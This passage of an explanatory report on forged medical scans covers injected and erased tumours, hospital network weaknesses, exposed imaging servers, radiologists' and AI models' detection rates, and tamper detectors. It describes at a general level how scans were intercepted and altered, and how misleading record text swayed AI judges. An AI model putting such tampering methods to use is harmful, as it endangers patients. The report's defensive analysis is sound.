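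### A comparison with cut-and-paste forgeries

People forged images long before generative models existed, so Mirsky and colleagues also tested a cruder method, pasting a nodule into a scan. One radiologist judged ten scans forged this way and ten authentic ones. The radiologist caught all ten forgeries but also rejected three authentic scans as fake, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 70%.

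The crude forgeries were probably easier to catch because a pasted patch tends not to match its new surroundings. CT scanners leave distinctive local patterns of noise, and Mirsky and colleagues note that the patterns in a copied patch can look out of place. If that is right, the generative model made the forged region fit better with the rest of the scan. The result also shows that human readers can recognise some forgeries, so a general inability to do so does not explain why the radiologists failed in the open trial.

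The perfect score on fakes came with three false alarms on authentic scans. Because the test included only ten authentic scans, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a rate of 7% would be a serious problem in a hospital, where nearly every scan is authentic.

### How far the results can be generalised

Three radiologists are very few. The 90 readings in the blind trial sound like a larger sample than they are, because they come from three people looking at the same 30 scans, and the most experienced of the three had worked for seven years. Mirsky and colleagues reply that the radiologists agreed closely with one another, with a *kappa* of 0.84. Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

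κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For example, two readers who each call half the scans cancerous would agree on half of them by chance. If they agreed on 92 out of 100, their kappa would be 0.84.

The reply is partly convincing. If the radiologists had given very different diagnoses, the result could have depended on which three took part, and the high kappa makes that less likely. But the three may share the same training and habits, so their agreement doesn't show that they represent the profession. Successful forgeries would also raise the agreement, because most radiologists will report a large, obvious nodule whether it is real or forged.

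Radiologists also seem to differ much more in recognising forgeries than in making diagnoses, so agreement about a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether other radiologists could recognise a forgery. The specialists in Zhou and colleagues' mammogram study varied widely in how many altered images they caught. *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?* (Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues, 2017) reports an older test with small generated pictures of lung nodules, in which two radiologists agreed only 45% of the time on which nodules were real. So the number of readers matters more for the open trial than for the blind one, and the kappa does not help much in judging the open trial.

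The experiment tested the attack only on lung cancer. Mirsky told the Washington Post that it would also work for brain tumours, heart disease, blood clots and several kinds of injury. That is plausible, but the mammogram results suggest that the quality of a forgery depends on the kind of image.

The diagnostic model may have seen the original versions of some test scans during training. Solaiyappan and Wen report that it was trained on LUNA, a public set of lung scans drawn from the same public collection as the test scans. It is unclear whether any overlap made the model easier or harder to fool, but the possibility makes the results of 30 of 30 and 26 of 30 a less reliable guide to how the model would perform on scans from new patients.

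Three-quarters of the scans in the blind trial and half of those in the open trial were forgeries, and such high rates can change how people behave. Radiologists who see one cancer after another may come to expect the next, which would make them more likely to accept an injected cancer as real. If they have been warned that forgeries are common in the set, they will probably suspect more authentic scans than they would in ordinary work. Neither trial therefore shows how many forgeries or false alarms a real hospital should expect.

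The radiologists also worked without the patients' earlier scans or clinical histories, which probably made the forgeries look more effective than they would be for a patient with a long record. A large nodule that was absent from a scan a month earlier should surprise a radiologist, and so should a known cancer that disappears without treatment. The experiment is more realistic for a patient having a first scan.

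Mirsky and colleagues conclude from the trials that human experts and advanced AI are both vulnerable if they fully trust their observations. They warn against "closed world assumptions", meaning the expectation that whatever one observes will follow the usual rules. A radiologist, for example, normally asks which disease would explain a spot and does not consider that somebody may have drawn it. In *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, the security writer Schneier (2019) extended the concern to all kinds of sensor data and predicted many similar demonstrations.

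In their early draft, Mirsky and colleagues suggested educating experts about the threat and training AI systems to question things they can't explain. Their open trial shows the weakness of relying on education. The radiologists had just learned about the attack, but they still missed most of the forgeries and doubted a good deal of authentic tissue. People who stop trusting their observations after a warning still need a way to find out which ones are false. More practically, Mirsky and colleagues advised hospitals to secure their networks and workstations and to check digital signatures on scans.

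## Access, motive and known cases

Mirsky and colleagues made their forgeries from research scans already on their own computers. A criminal would face more obstacles. The experiment describes a real danger to patients only if someone can reach a hospital's images, has a reason to alter them, and finds this easier than other ways of getting the same result, and if the patient's later care does not undo the damage. There is good evidence that people can reach the images, but much less that anyone would find altering them worth the trouble.

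### Getting into a hospital's network

In 2019, with a working hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues scanned a medical dummy there, then intercepted and altered the images on the hospital's internal network, which had no effective protection for them. Staff passwords also crossed the network in readable form. The researchers reported the problems to the hospital and its PACS supplier, and learned from their inquiries that hospitals don't commonly encrypt this internal traffic. One reason is that older equipment often can't handle encryption, and another is the mistaken belief that a network with no direct internet connection doesn't need it.

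The test took place at a single hospital and used a dummy, so no treatment depended on the scans. It shows that an outsider could alter scans on a real hospital network, but not that the altered scans would have changed anyone's care.

Some hospitals still have the same weakness. In July 2026, SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* described an assessment in which the security tester Dahvid Schloss found patient data, including Social Security numbers, travelling unencrypted. According to the article, this happens because hospitals put the speed and availability of their machines ahead of security.

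Criminals also obtain hospital logins. Paganini (2026) reported in *Open Directories Expose a Crew Targeting US Hospitals and Law Firms* that a group of intruders had left its servers open to the public, with stolen US hospital credentials on them. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Crew Left Its Servers Open, Exposing Hospital and Law-Firm Targets* (2026), the files included 8,460 email addresses from one hospital system and a record of a remote connection to its network, but no proof that the group had taken patient data.

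Employees already have access. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders, though that figure presumably includes many attacks that didn't alter records. Access is therefore the easiest of the four premises to accept, at least when the attacker is an employee or a determined intruder.

### Imaging servers on the open internet

Some medical imaging systems can be reached from anywhere in the world. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search in 2019. In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues scanned the internet more thoroughly and counted 3,979 (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). All 3,979 accepted unencrypted, unauthenticated connections, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. None of the systems they identified needed to be directly on the internet to work.

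The two figures don't show that exposure doubled, because the methods were so different. The 2026 scan first turned up 6,646 apparent DICOM systems, and the researchers discarded 2,625 of them as decoys or other false signals. (Security researchers set up decoy servers, known as *honeypots*, to watch what attackers do.)

A security company's count was close to theirs. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, found 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025, only five of them on the port that DICOM reserves for standard encrypted connections. But their total includes 1,175 servers that didn't identify their software, which Yaben and colleagues treated as a sign of a decoy, so the agreement between the two totals may be partly a coincidence.

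Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, but the ownership database they used is incomplete, so it is also unclear how many of these servers belong to hospitals. About half of the systems they reached in January were unreachable by April, probably because many were temporary or had changed address. For ethical reasons, the researchers never requested patient records or tried to change any, so they inferred the danger of tampering from the missing safeguards. But they cite earlier work by the security researcher Yazdanmehr, who found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 exposed servers, so at least some of these machines evidently hold real patients' data.

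Makers of imaging software share the blame. In 2019 Schneier wrote that he didn't think the medical device industry had thought "at all" about data integrity and authentication. When Yaben and colleagues installed six imaging programs from five vendors, none required users to prove their identity before making a DICOM connection, and none encrypted the images. Most of the vendors they contacted were resistant or sceptical, and some blamed their customers for setting up the software badly. Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) describes the November 2026 recall of IntelePACS, a PACS, over a critical security flaw.

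An exposed server gives forgers an opportunity, but few visitors seem interested in forgery. For *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) ran realistic decoy imaging servers over 424 days, though up to two months of logs are missing. The servers recorded 26 searches for patient data and one attempt to retrieve a study. Fifteen of the searches came from a single university address and were probably part of a research project. The decoys accepted uploads, but nobody tried to plant an image.

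This is useful evidence about people who scan the internet for easy targets, and it suggests that they want to copy data. We can learn little from it about attackers with a particular victim in mind, because they would go to the archive that holds the victim's scans, not to a server full of invented patients. Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that decoys inside real health-care networks might attract more advanced attackers.

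### The Contec patient monitors

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that an attacker could remotely take control of the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, and corrupt its data. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an attacker could do this to every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs.

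Both agencies said that the monitor's software contained a *backdoor*, a hidden function that lets outsiders get past its security. Researchers who examined the software thought it had an insecure design rather than a backdoor, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. The difference matters for judging the manufacturer, but the patient faces much the same risk either way.

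The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with these flaws. It told staff to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition, and to stop using any monitor that relied on remote viewing. In July 2025 it announced a patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking, so that only someone in the room can read it. That person can check the readings by looking at the patient, which a radiologist cannot do with a lung scan.

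### Who would gain from a false scan?

Mirsky and colleagues list many possible motives, including insurance fraud, extortion, research sabotage, election interference and murder. Most of these goals are realistic, but attackers can usually achieve them with a simpler method.

In the extortion scenario, a criminal alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. Ordinary ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, is simpler. Yaben and colleagues note that ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare in 2024 forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances. By contrast, a criminal who alters scans must first convince the hospital that the threat is real, and the hospital may be able to restore clean copies. In an interview published by JD Supra, a legal news site, Mirsky recommended regular offline backups so that hospitals can do this.

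What is known about attackers suggests that they make money in simpler ways than forging evidence. According to ThreatRoundup, the group with the stolen hospital logins seems to have made most of its money from gambling and spam. Healthcare in Europe also chose ransomware for the headline of *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), its report on a conference session where people who wrote new US cybersecurity guidelines discussed the threats to imaging departments.

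Forging a medical scan would be a slow and unreliable way to kill someone. The attacker would need to know when and where the victim was being scanned, reach the images before the radiologist did, and hope that nobody repeated the test. Erasing a cancer from a scan can harm only a victim who already has one. Someone able to do all this could probably find a more reliable way to hurt the victim.

The political scenario, in which someone adds a cancer to a candidate's scan and the candidate withdraws from the race, is harder to dismiss. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding a fake cancer can succeed even if no treatment follows, because the attacker may only need to frighten the patient. Months of follow-up scans could disrupt a career even if every one was reassuring, so a corrected diagnosis would come too late to defeat the attack. However, a candidate with good doctors would presumably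 get a new scan elsewhere before giving up an election, and spreading rumours about the candidate's health would require no access to a hospital.

Insurance fraud fits the premises best. A claimant can get a copy of their own scan without breaking into anything, and nobody's treatment needs to go wrong. Mirsky told JD Supra that this kind of fraud could become more common because it is "much simpler" than attacking a hospital. The overseer here is an insurance assessor, who may never meet the claimant. Requesting the images directly from the hospital is a good defence, unless the claimant has altered the hospital's copy too.

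### Known and suspected cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously altering a patient's images in a working hospital. When the lung experiment was new, The HIPAA Journal's *Malware Alters CT Scans and Creates and Removes Tumors* stated that criminals were not using the researchers' software in real attacks. Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, a later article about mammograms, said such hacks were unknown outside research. Both articles are old, but more recent work hasn't documented a case either. In their October 2026 review, Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-generated health misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to clinical harm.

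AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes deliberate manipulation of chest X-rays at a National Health Service trust in the east of England, which supposedly caused an AI diagnostic system to misclassify images for about six weeks. The story shouldn't count as a confirmed case, because the site's authorship is unknown and the article doesn't name the trust, so readers can't check it with the hospital. Even if the story is accurate, the X-rays may still have looked correct to a radiologist, since the headline describes an "adversarial attack" on the AI system.

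Image fraud outside patient care is a separate problem. Scientific journals, for example, have retracted papers because researchers manipulated images. Such cases show that people will falsify images when they have something to gain. But these researchers controlled their images from the start, so their cases can't be used to judge how easily an outsider could change a hospital's records. This kind of fraud usually harms other researchers, or harms patients only indirectly.

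The same distinction applies to insurance claims and lawsuits. Mickael Tordjman, who led a study of AI-generated X-rays, warned in Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* of fraudulent lawsuits based on invented fractures. Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* reports that Tordjman is also concerned about fake insurance claims and thinks hackers who now steal patient data may "in the future" insert false data. He knows the technology well, but these are forecasts, and he doesn't base them on known cases.

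Mirsky told JD Supra that tampering would probably become a more evident problem within two to four years, as the technology became more accessible. The interview dates from around the time of the 2019 study, so that period ended in about 2023. The technology did become more accessible (Tordjman's team made realistic X-rays with ChatGPT), but no confirmed hospital case followed. Making the image may never have been the main obstacle. Or, as Mirsky himself suggested, somebody may have already tampered with scans without anyone finding out.

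### How much does the lack of reports prove?

Later care can correct the misdiagnosis without exposing the forged scan. If a biopsy finds no cancer, the doctor will usually conclude that the nodule was benign or that the radiologist was mistaken. A cancer that was erased from a scan and found a year later looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. To detect the forgery, someone would have to suspect tampering and compare the stored scan with a reliable original, if one still existed.

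A simple calculation gives an idea of how weak the silence is as evidence. Suppose that N forgeries have taken place, and that each has an independent probability p of becoming public. The probability of hearing about none of them is

(1 − p)^N

Nobody knows p, so these values are only illustrations. If one forgery in ten becomes public, there is about a 5% chance that none of 28 forgeries would have come to light, so it would be surprising if there had been many more than that. If only one in a hundred becomes public, the same reasoning allows for about 300. A few hundred forgeries would be a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of CT scans that Americans have each year, though they would matter a great deal to the patients affected.

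The calculation also shows that the silence is only weak evidence against rare attacks. With p at 1%, there is about a 61% chance that 50 secret forgeries would all go unreported. With no forgeries, silence would be certain, so it should reduce the odds of "50 cases" against "no cases" by only about 40%. The silence is much better evidence against widespread tampering, because thousands of forgeries would probably have produced at least one public case even if each was very hard to notice.

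The value of p also depends on the motive. An extortionist has to tell the hospital what has happened, and a terrorist usually wants the public to know. Such forgeries would probably come to light, although a hospital might pay and keep quiet, so the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that they are rare. It is much weaker evidence about forgeries by murderers, who want the death to look natural, or by insurance cheats, who want the claim to look routine.

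Secrecy could explain why there are no reports of attacks, but there would also be no reports if nobody had ever forged a patient's scan. Any estimate of the risk has to rest mostly on what attackers are known to want and how hard their alternatives are. Both suggest that the risk to an ordinary patient is low. It is higher for people whose illness would benefit someone else, such as political leaders.

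The network in the 2019 test exposed staff passwords as well as scans. Stolen passwords are useful to the data thieves and ransomware gangs that hospitals already face, so a hospital has good reason to encrypt its internal traffic even while the question remains unsettled.

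## How well people and general AI models recognise forged images

A forged scan might never be discovered if the people who look at it see nothing wrong. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people notice forgeries since the 2019 lung experiment, in which Mirsky and colleagues altered small regions of real scans. Most of the later studies used *synthetic images*, which a model generates whole.

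As in the lung experiment, it matters whether readers know about the forgeries. Suspecting a forgery unprompted is a different ability from sorting real images from fake ones after a warning. People make many mistakes even after a warning, but they seem to do far worse without one.

### Noticing a fake without a warning

Tordjman and colleagues tested both abilities in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology* in March 2026. They recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries and used 264 X-ray images, half of them synthetic. Before they knew the study's purpose, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 images and gave diagnoses. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive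 Even Top Radiologists*.

The 41% is a share of radiologists, but it is easily mistaken for a share of images. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* reported that radiologists correctly identified fake images only 41% of the time. The confusion may come from RSNA's news release, which says that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images" without specifying what the percentage counts. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) correctly reports the figure as a share of radiologists.

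The mistake makes unwarned radiologists look much more alert than they were. The set contained 77 synthetic images, and a radiologist could join the seven by becoming suspicious of only a few. If each radiologist had really caught 41% of the fakes, practically all 17 would have noticed something. Suppose instead that every fake has the same small, independent probability q of arousing suspicion. The share of radiologists who notice at least one is then

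1 − (1 − q)^77

which comes to 41% when q is about 0.7%. Suspicion doesn't really work this way, since some people are warier than others and one odd image makes the next look odd too. But the calculation shows that the result is compatible with a very low chance of catching any particular fake.

Radiologists would probably do worse than 41% in a hospital, where nobody asks them at the end of the day whether the images looked unusual, and where fakes don't make up half the images. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for seven out of 17 runs from about 22% to 64%.

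Blum reports that 76% of the radiologists didn't know that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays, so most had little reason to be suspicious. They diagnosed both the fake and the real images with around 92% accuracy, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. The fakes evidently showed the intended disease clearly enough for a radiologist to act on.

### Sorting real from fake after a warning

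Tordjman and colleagues then told the radiologists about the synthetic images and asked them to sort real from fake. They were right 75% of the time on the set with images from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and 70% on a separate set of chest X-rays with fakes from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers built to generate such X-rays. The five-point gap could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The 75% can't be compared with the 41% detection rate from before the warning, because the 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of their judgements about images.

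Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. RSNA's release gives a range of 62% to 78% for the RoentGen set, but the abstract gives those numbers as the 95% confidence interval for the average, so the release may have mislabelled them.

Two other studies from 2026 found similar or slightly better results. Cronshaw and Williams showed 182 radiologists 20 synthetic images and ten real ones, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray images. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists recognised 75.0% of the fakes and accepted 83.4% of the real images. They did best on X-rays and worst on CT, and only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT scan. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Isik and colleagues (2026) tested 16 radiologists on 60 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, and the radiologists' average accuracy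 was 80.1%.

Radiologists did much worse in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). Four radiologists viewed 320 real chest X-rays of people with heart or lung disease, mixed with 1,280 synthetic ones. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images (sensitivity) and accepted 92.4% of the real ones (specificity). Half of the synthetic images were generated from a text description alone, and the radiologists caught 56.1% of these. For the other half, the image generator also received a real X-ray of a healthy person and added disease to it. The radiologists caught 34.0% of those. Wang and colleagues suggest that a real X-ray supplies believable anatomy and texture, which a model working from text has to invent.

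The lowest recognition rate comes from a medical imaging study that was not about forgery. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) converted standard MRI scans of pituitary tumours, which grow at the base of the brain, into another type of MRI image that helps surgeons judge how firm a tumour is. Two neuroradiologists who tried to tell the converted images from real ones recognised 19.3% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 16.7% of the real ones, so they were barely more likely to flag a synthetic image than a real one.

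Experts also had trouble recognising images from older generators. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues, 2022), ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons tried to tell 30 real knee X-rays from 30 synthetic ones. Their average accuracy was 61%.

### Why an average would mislead

Averaging these results would not give a meaningful detection rate for doctors, partly because some of the percentages are sensitivities and others are overall accuracies, which depend on the mix of images. Wang and colleagues' radiologists were right in only 54.5% of their readings because four out of five images were synthetic, and they tended to miss those. Labelling every image synthetic would have scored 80% on that set. On an even mix, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy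 of 68.7%.

Sensitivity alone is no better, because it depends on how readily a person says "fake". Psychologists separate this readiness from the underlying ability with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means performance no better than guessing. A person who doesn't lean towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, and 84% with a d′ of 2, on an even mix of real and forged images.

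| Study | Readers | Fakes recognised | Real images accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prezja and colleagues, knee X-rays | 15 | 60% | 63% | 0.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, pituitary MRI | 2 | 19% | 83% | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, chest X-rays | 4 | 45% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Cronshaw and Williams in AuntMinnie, mixed images | 182 | 75% | 83% | 1.6 |

The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study caught a smaller share of fakes than the knee specialists did in 2022 because they wanted more evidence before calling an image synthetic, but they were considerably better at telling real images from fake ones. These d′ values are rough, since they pool people with different habits and assume normal distributions.

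How well people recognise forged images depends at least as much on the generator as on the reader. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* found that doctors recognised nearly every image from an older kind of model but took more than three-quarters of those from a newer diffusion model for real or slightly modified photographs. Averaging the two results would hide this difference. Researchers also choose which fakes to show. Wong and colleagues had a radiologist discard images with glaring faults before the test, which presumably made it harder, yet their readers did better on RoentGen's images than Tordjman and colleagues' readers had.

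With 182 radiologists, Cronshaw and Williams could estimate precisely how hard their 20 fakes were to spot, but their result is much weaker evidence about synthetic CT or MRI scans in general. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images, 50 of which included human readers. The studies' methods varied so much that the review described the findings without formally pooling them.

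### General AI models as judges

A hospital or insurer might ask a general AI model, the kind behind a chatbot, whether an image is authentic. Tordjman and colleagues tested four models on this question, and Wong and colleagues tested six, most of them newer. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly, with the radiologists' averages for comparison.

| Judge | Tordjman and colleagues: 154 X-rays, fakes from GPT-4o | Wong and colleagues: 60 chest X-rays, fakes from RoentGen |
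|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | – |
| GPT-5 | 83% | – |
| GPT 5.2 Thinking | – | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | – | 65.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | – | 58.3% |
| Llama 4 | 59% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | – | 50.0% |
| Radiologists | 75% | 80.1% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored higher than the average radiologist on GPT-4o's images. OpenAI makes both models, which may help them recognise images from their own family. GPT-4o still missed some of its own images. On the RoentGen images in the same study, the four models' scores ranged from 52% to 89%, so at least one could do well on another developer's fakes.

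All six models in Wong and colleagues' test scored below the radiologists. With only 60 images, the test can't reliably rank the top three models, and the 95% confidence interval for the best model's score runs from about 59% to 81%. The models also rated their own confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.8 but was wrong on a third of the images, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a confident answer is right. These models date from 2025, and current ones may score differently.

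In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models could detect real chest X-rays and skin photographs that an AI system had edited to show a different diagnosis. Many of the models recognised most authentic images but caught few of the edited ones when given the image alone.

The models also sometimes reversed their verdict on an image when Chiu and colleagues changed only the text of the patient's record. In the cases they followed up, telling a model to ignore the misleading entry mostly failed, while having it judge the image without the record worked much better. A model that reads an image and a record together may therefore be basing its verdict on the record, so an overseer who wants to check the image should have the model assess it before showing it the record.

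### Why trained readers miss so many

One explanation is inattention, since radiologists are looking for disease, not forgery. *When expertise fails*, a study of dermatologists, gives this some support. Participants saw a synthetic photograph of vitiligo, a disease that leaves pale patches on the skin. The leading experts diagnosed the disease but tended to miss the forgery. Once told the image was fake, they readily pointed out biological impossibilities, such as hair in the wrong colour for the patch, so they apparently had the knowledge but hadn't used it. The study illustrates the idea well, but it is weak evidence because it used only one image.

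Wong and colleagues' eye-tracking data suggest that looking too briefly isn't why radiologists miss synthetic images. The radiologists spent an average of 26.5 seconds on each image when they were diagnosing it and didn't know about the fakes, but only 8.9 seconds when they were judging its authenticity. Their pupils were smaller for synthetic images even before they were told about the fakes, which Wong and colleagues interpret as an implicit sign that the images seemed different. But pupils also shrink when a picture is brighter, so differences in brightness may explain the effect.

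People still make errors after a warning, when inattention can't be the explanation. Some of these errors come from expecting images to be authentic, a sensible habit in a hospital that seems to persist even when people know it is unsafe. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study said "synthetic" in 37.5% of their readings, although 80% of the images were synthetic. Nobody had told them the proportion. Wu and colleagues also noted a strong tendency to answer "real".

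But greater suspicion wouldn't have helped the two neuroradiologists. They flagged real and synthetic images at almost the same rate, so flagging more images would have brought more false alarms along with more hits. Some synthetic images may contain nothing that a person can see and recognise as wrong.

Another possible explanation is that radiologists have nothing to compare a suspicious image with. To test this, Wang and colleagues went back to the fakes each radiologist had missed and selected those based on a real X-ray. They showed the radiologist each fake beside a real X-ray of someone with the same disease and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1% of 894 pairs for one image generator and 84.4% of 796 pairs for the other.

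That is a large improvement, since they had all missed these images before, but guessing alone would give 50%. If the radiologists guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they actually recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes. They also knew that each pair contained exactly one fake, so a habit of answering "real" could no longer lower their scores. The experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing two images from the benefit of knowing that one was fake. Wang and colleagues add that doctors usually have no matched real image in routine work.

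### Small changes to real images

A synthetic X-ray can show signs of forgery anywhere in the picture. Tordjman and colleagues found that the fakes were often too symmetrical, with overly smooth bones and an unnaturally even grain. Those signs are of little use for detecting a local alteration like the ones in the lung experiment, because almost all of the picture is a genuine recording of the patient. The 75% figure from studies of synthetic images therefore shouldn't be applied to tampered scans. In CT-GAN's open trial, radiologists who had been warned about forgeries still missed most of them.

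Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Detection fell by 22 percentage points when the generator started from a real X-ray, even though it redrew the whole image and could still leave faults outside the diseased area. A smaller edit might be even harder to detect, but they didn't test one.

Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Forgeries Fool Experts and Automated Detectors*, describes another study of altered images, this time from laboratory research. A generative model changed pictures of protein tests and tumours so that a treatment seemed to have a different effect. Twenty-four reviewers with PhDs judged 104 images and were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The study used one generative model and no medical scans, so it is only indirect evidence about radiologists.

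### What experience and training can add

Years of practice don't seem to help much. The radiologists in Tordjman and colleagues' study had 0 to 40 years of experience, which didn't correlate with their accuracy. Cronshaw and Williams also found no effect of experience, and there was none in the study of colon polyps. This makes sense if people learn from feedback, because radiologists almost never find out that an image was fake.

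Expertise in the body part shown seems to help a little. In Tordjman and colleagues' study, specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. In Cronshaw and Williams' study, radiologists were right 80.7% of the time on images that matched their specialty and 76.9% on others.

Wang and colleagues' paired test is a partial exception to the finding about experience. The radiologist with 20 years of practice chose correctly in about 98% of the pairs, and the one with four years in about 69%. Experience may help more when readers can compare two images, but four people are too few to establish that. When the radiologists saw images one at a time, the one with 13 years of practice caught 146 of the 320 fakes that one generator had made from real X-rays, more than either of the two senior readers, and the one with four years caught 15.

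Tordjman and colleagues call for training and have published a set of real and fake X-rays with quizzes. Wang and colleagues suggest teaching with side-by-side pairs. Neither study tested whether such training works, so the best evidence comes from experiments with photographs of faces.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. Afterwards, the trained group scored 2.79 percentage points higher than the control group and 3.69 points higher than before the session. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports more encouraging results. Training helped with most of the synthetic faces, including those without obvious flaws. The paper also cites a different training procedure with a large effect that lasted at least 20 days. Most people have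 looked at faces all their lives, so it is unclear whether similar training would work for chest X-rays.

Training made the 184 volunteers better at recognising synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones, so they had learned, at least in part, to say "fake" more often. Training radiologists to spot synthetic images could easily have the same effect, because some healthy people have very straight spines and symmetrical lungs. A radiologist who has learned to distrust these features will doubt some genuine images. Such training may also become outdated when a new generator stops making the same mistakes.

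Researchers who test a course for radiologists should therefore report its effect on real images as well as on fakes. Even without training, the radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study called real X-rays synthetic in 97 of 1,280 readings, and all of those X-rays came from ill people.

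## Tamper detectors, and what accuracy means when forgeries are rare

People and general AI models miss many forged images, so researchers have built programs specifically to find forgeries. The best of these *detectors* correctly classify more than 95% of the images in published tests, but that figure depends heavily on which forged and authentic images are in the test. If only a few scans in a hospital's archive were forged, even a detector that really was right 96% of the time would raise hundreds of false alarms for every forgery it caught.

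Most detectors are neural networks trained on images labelled authentic or forged, though some are trained on authentic images alone. A detector gives each new image a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

### What a detector looks for

Every real scan contains random noise, which depends on the machine and the tissue. Generative models tend to imitate anatomy better than noise. Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2024), in *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, built a detector around this weakness. It uses a diffusion model, which is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, and they trained it only on authentic scans. The model performs one small cleaning step on the suspect image, and the detector measures how much the pixels change:

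score = average of (pixel before − pixel after)²

The cleaning step should leave real tissue mostly alone and change synthetic tissue more, so a high score is suspicious.

Other detectors examine an image's frequencies. The Fourier transform separates an image into broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged the strength of each frequency across many CT slices. In authentic slices, the strength fell smoothly from low to high frequencies. In AI-generated slices, the pattern had streaks and uneven patches that differed between generators.

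A forgery can also contain anatomical errors. For *MedForge* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues worked with doctors on guidelines for spotting altered images. The guidelines cover texture, such as a blurred edge around a lesion, and structure, such as a blood vessel in the retina that stops abruptly. They also cover the expected effects of disease. For example, a large brain tumour usually pushes on the tissue around it, so one surrounded by undisturbed brain is suspicious.

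The MedForge detector marks a suspicious region and explains its reasons before it gives a verdict. A version that gave only a verdict was very slightly more accurate (99.42% against 99.23%), so the value of the explanation is that a radiologist can check it. But a detector can evidently reach the right verdict and give a poor reason for it. When Chen and colleagues trained a version that gave reasons without marking a region, its accuracy was 99.31%, but the quality of its explanations, as rated by another AI model, fell from 90.2 to 53.9 out of 100.

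The last kind of clue comes from the physics of the scanner. An MRI machine records its measurements as frequencies, known as *k-space*, and computes the picture from them. In *The K-Space Signature*, Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to finished brain scans to approximate this data, then subtracted the average of many authentic scans to remove the anatomy that brains share. The remaining traces differed by manufacturer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the traces of two General Electric models had a similarity of 0.97, while those of General Electric and Siemens models had a similarity of about −0.76.

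The synthetic scans in the same study resembled those from Siemens machines, with similarities of 0.67 to 0.84. Raciti and colleagues think the generators learned from Siemens scans and copied the machines' traces along with the anatomy. If so, a familiar scanner trace doesn't prove that a scanner made the image. The method also starts from the finished image, so it can't check the image against the scanner's original measurements.

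### Why camera forensics transfers poorly to CT

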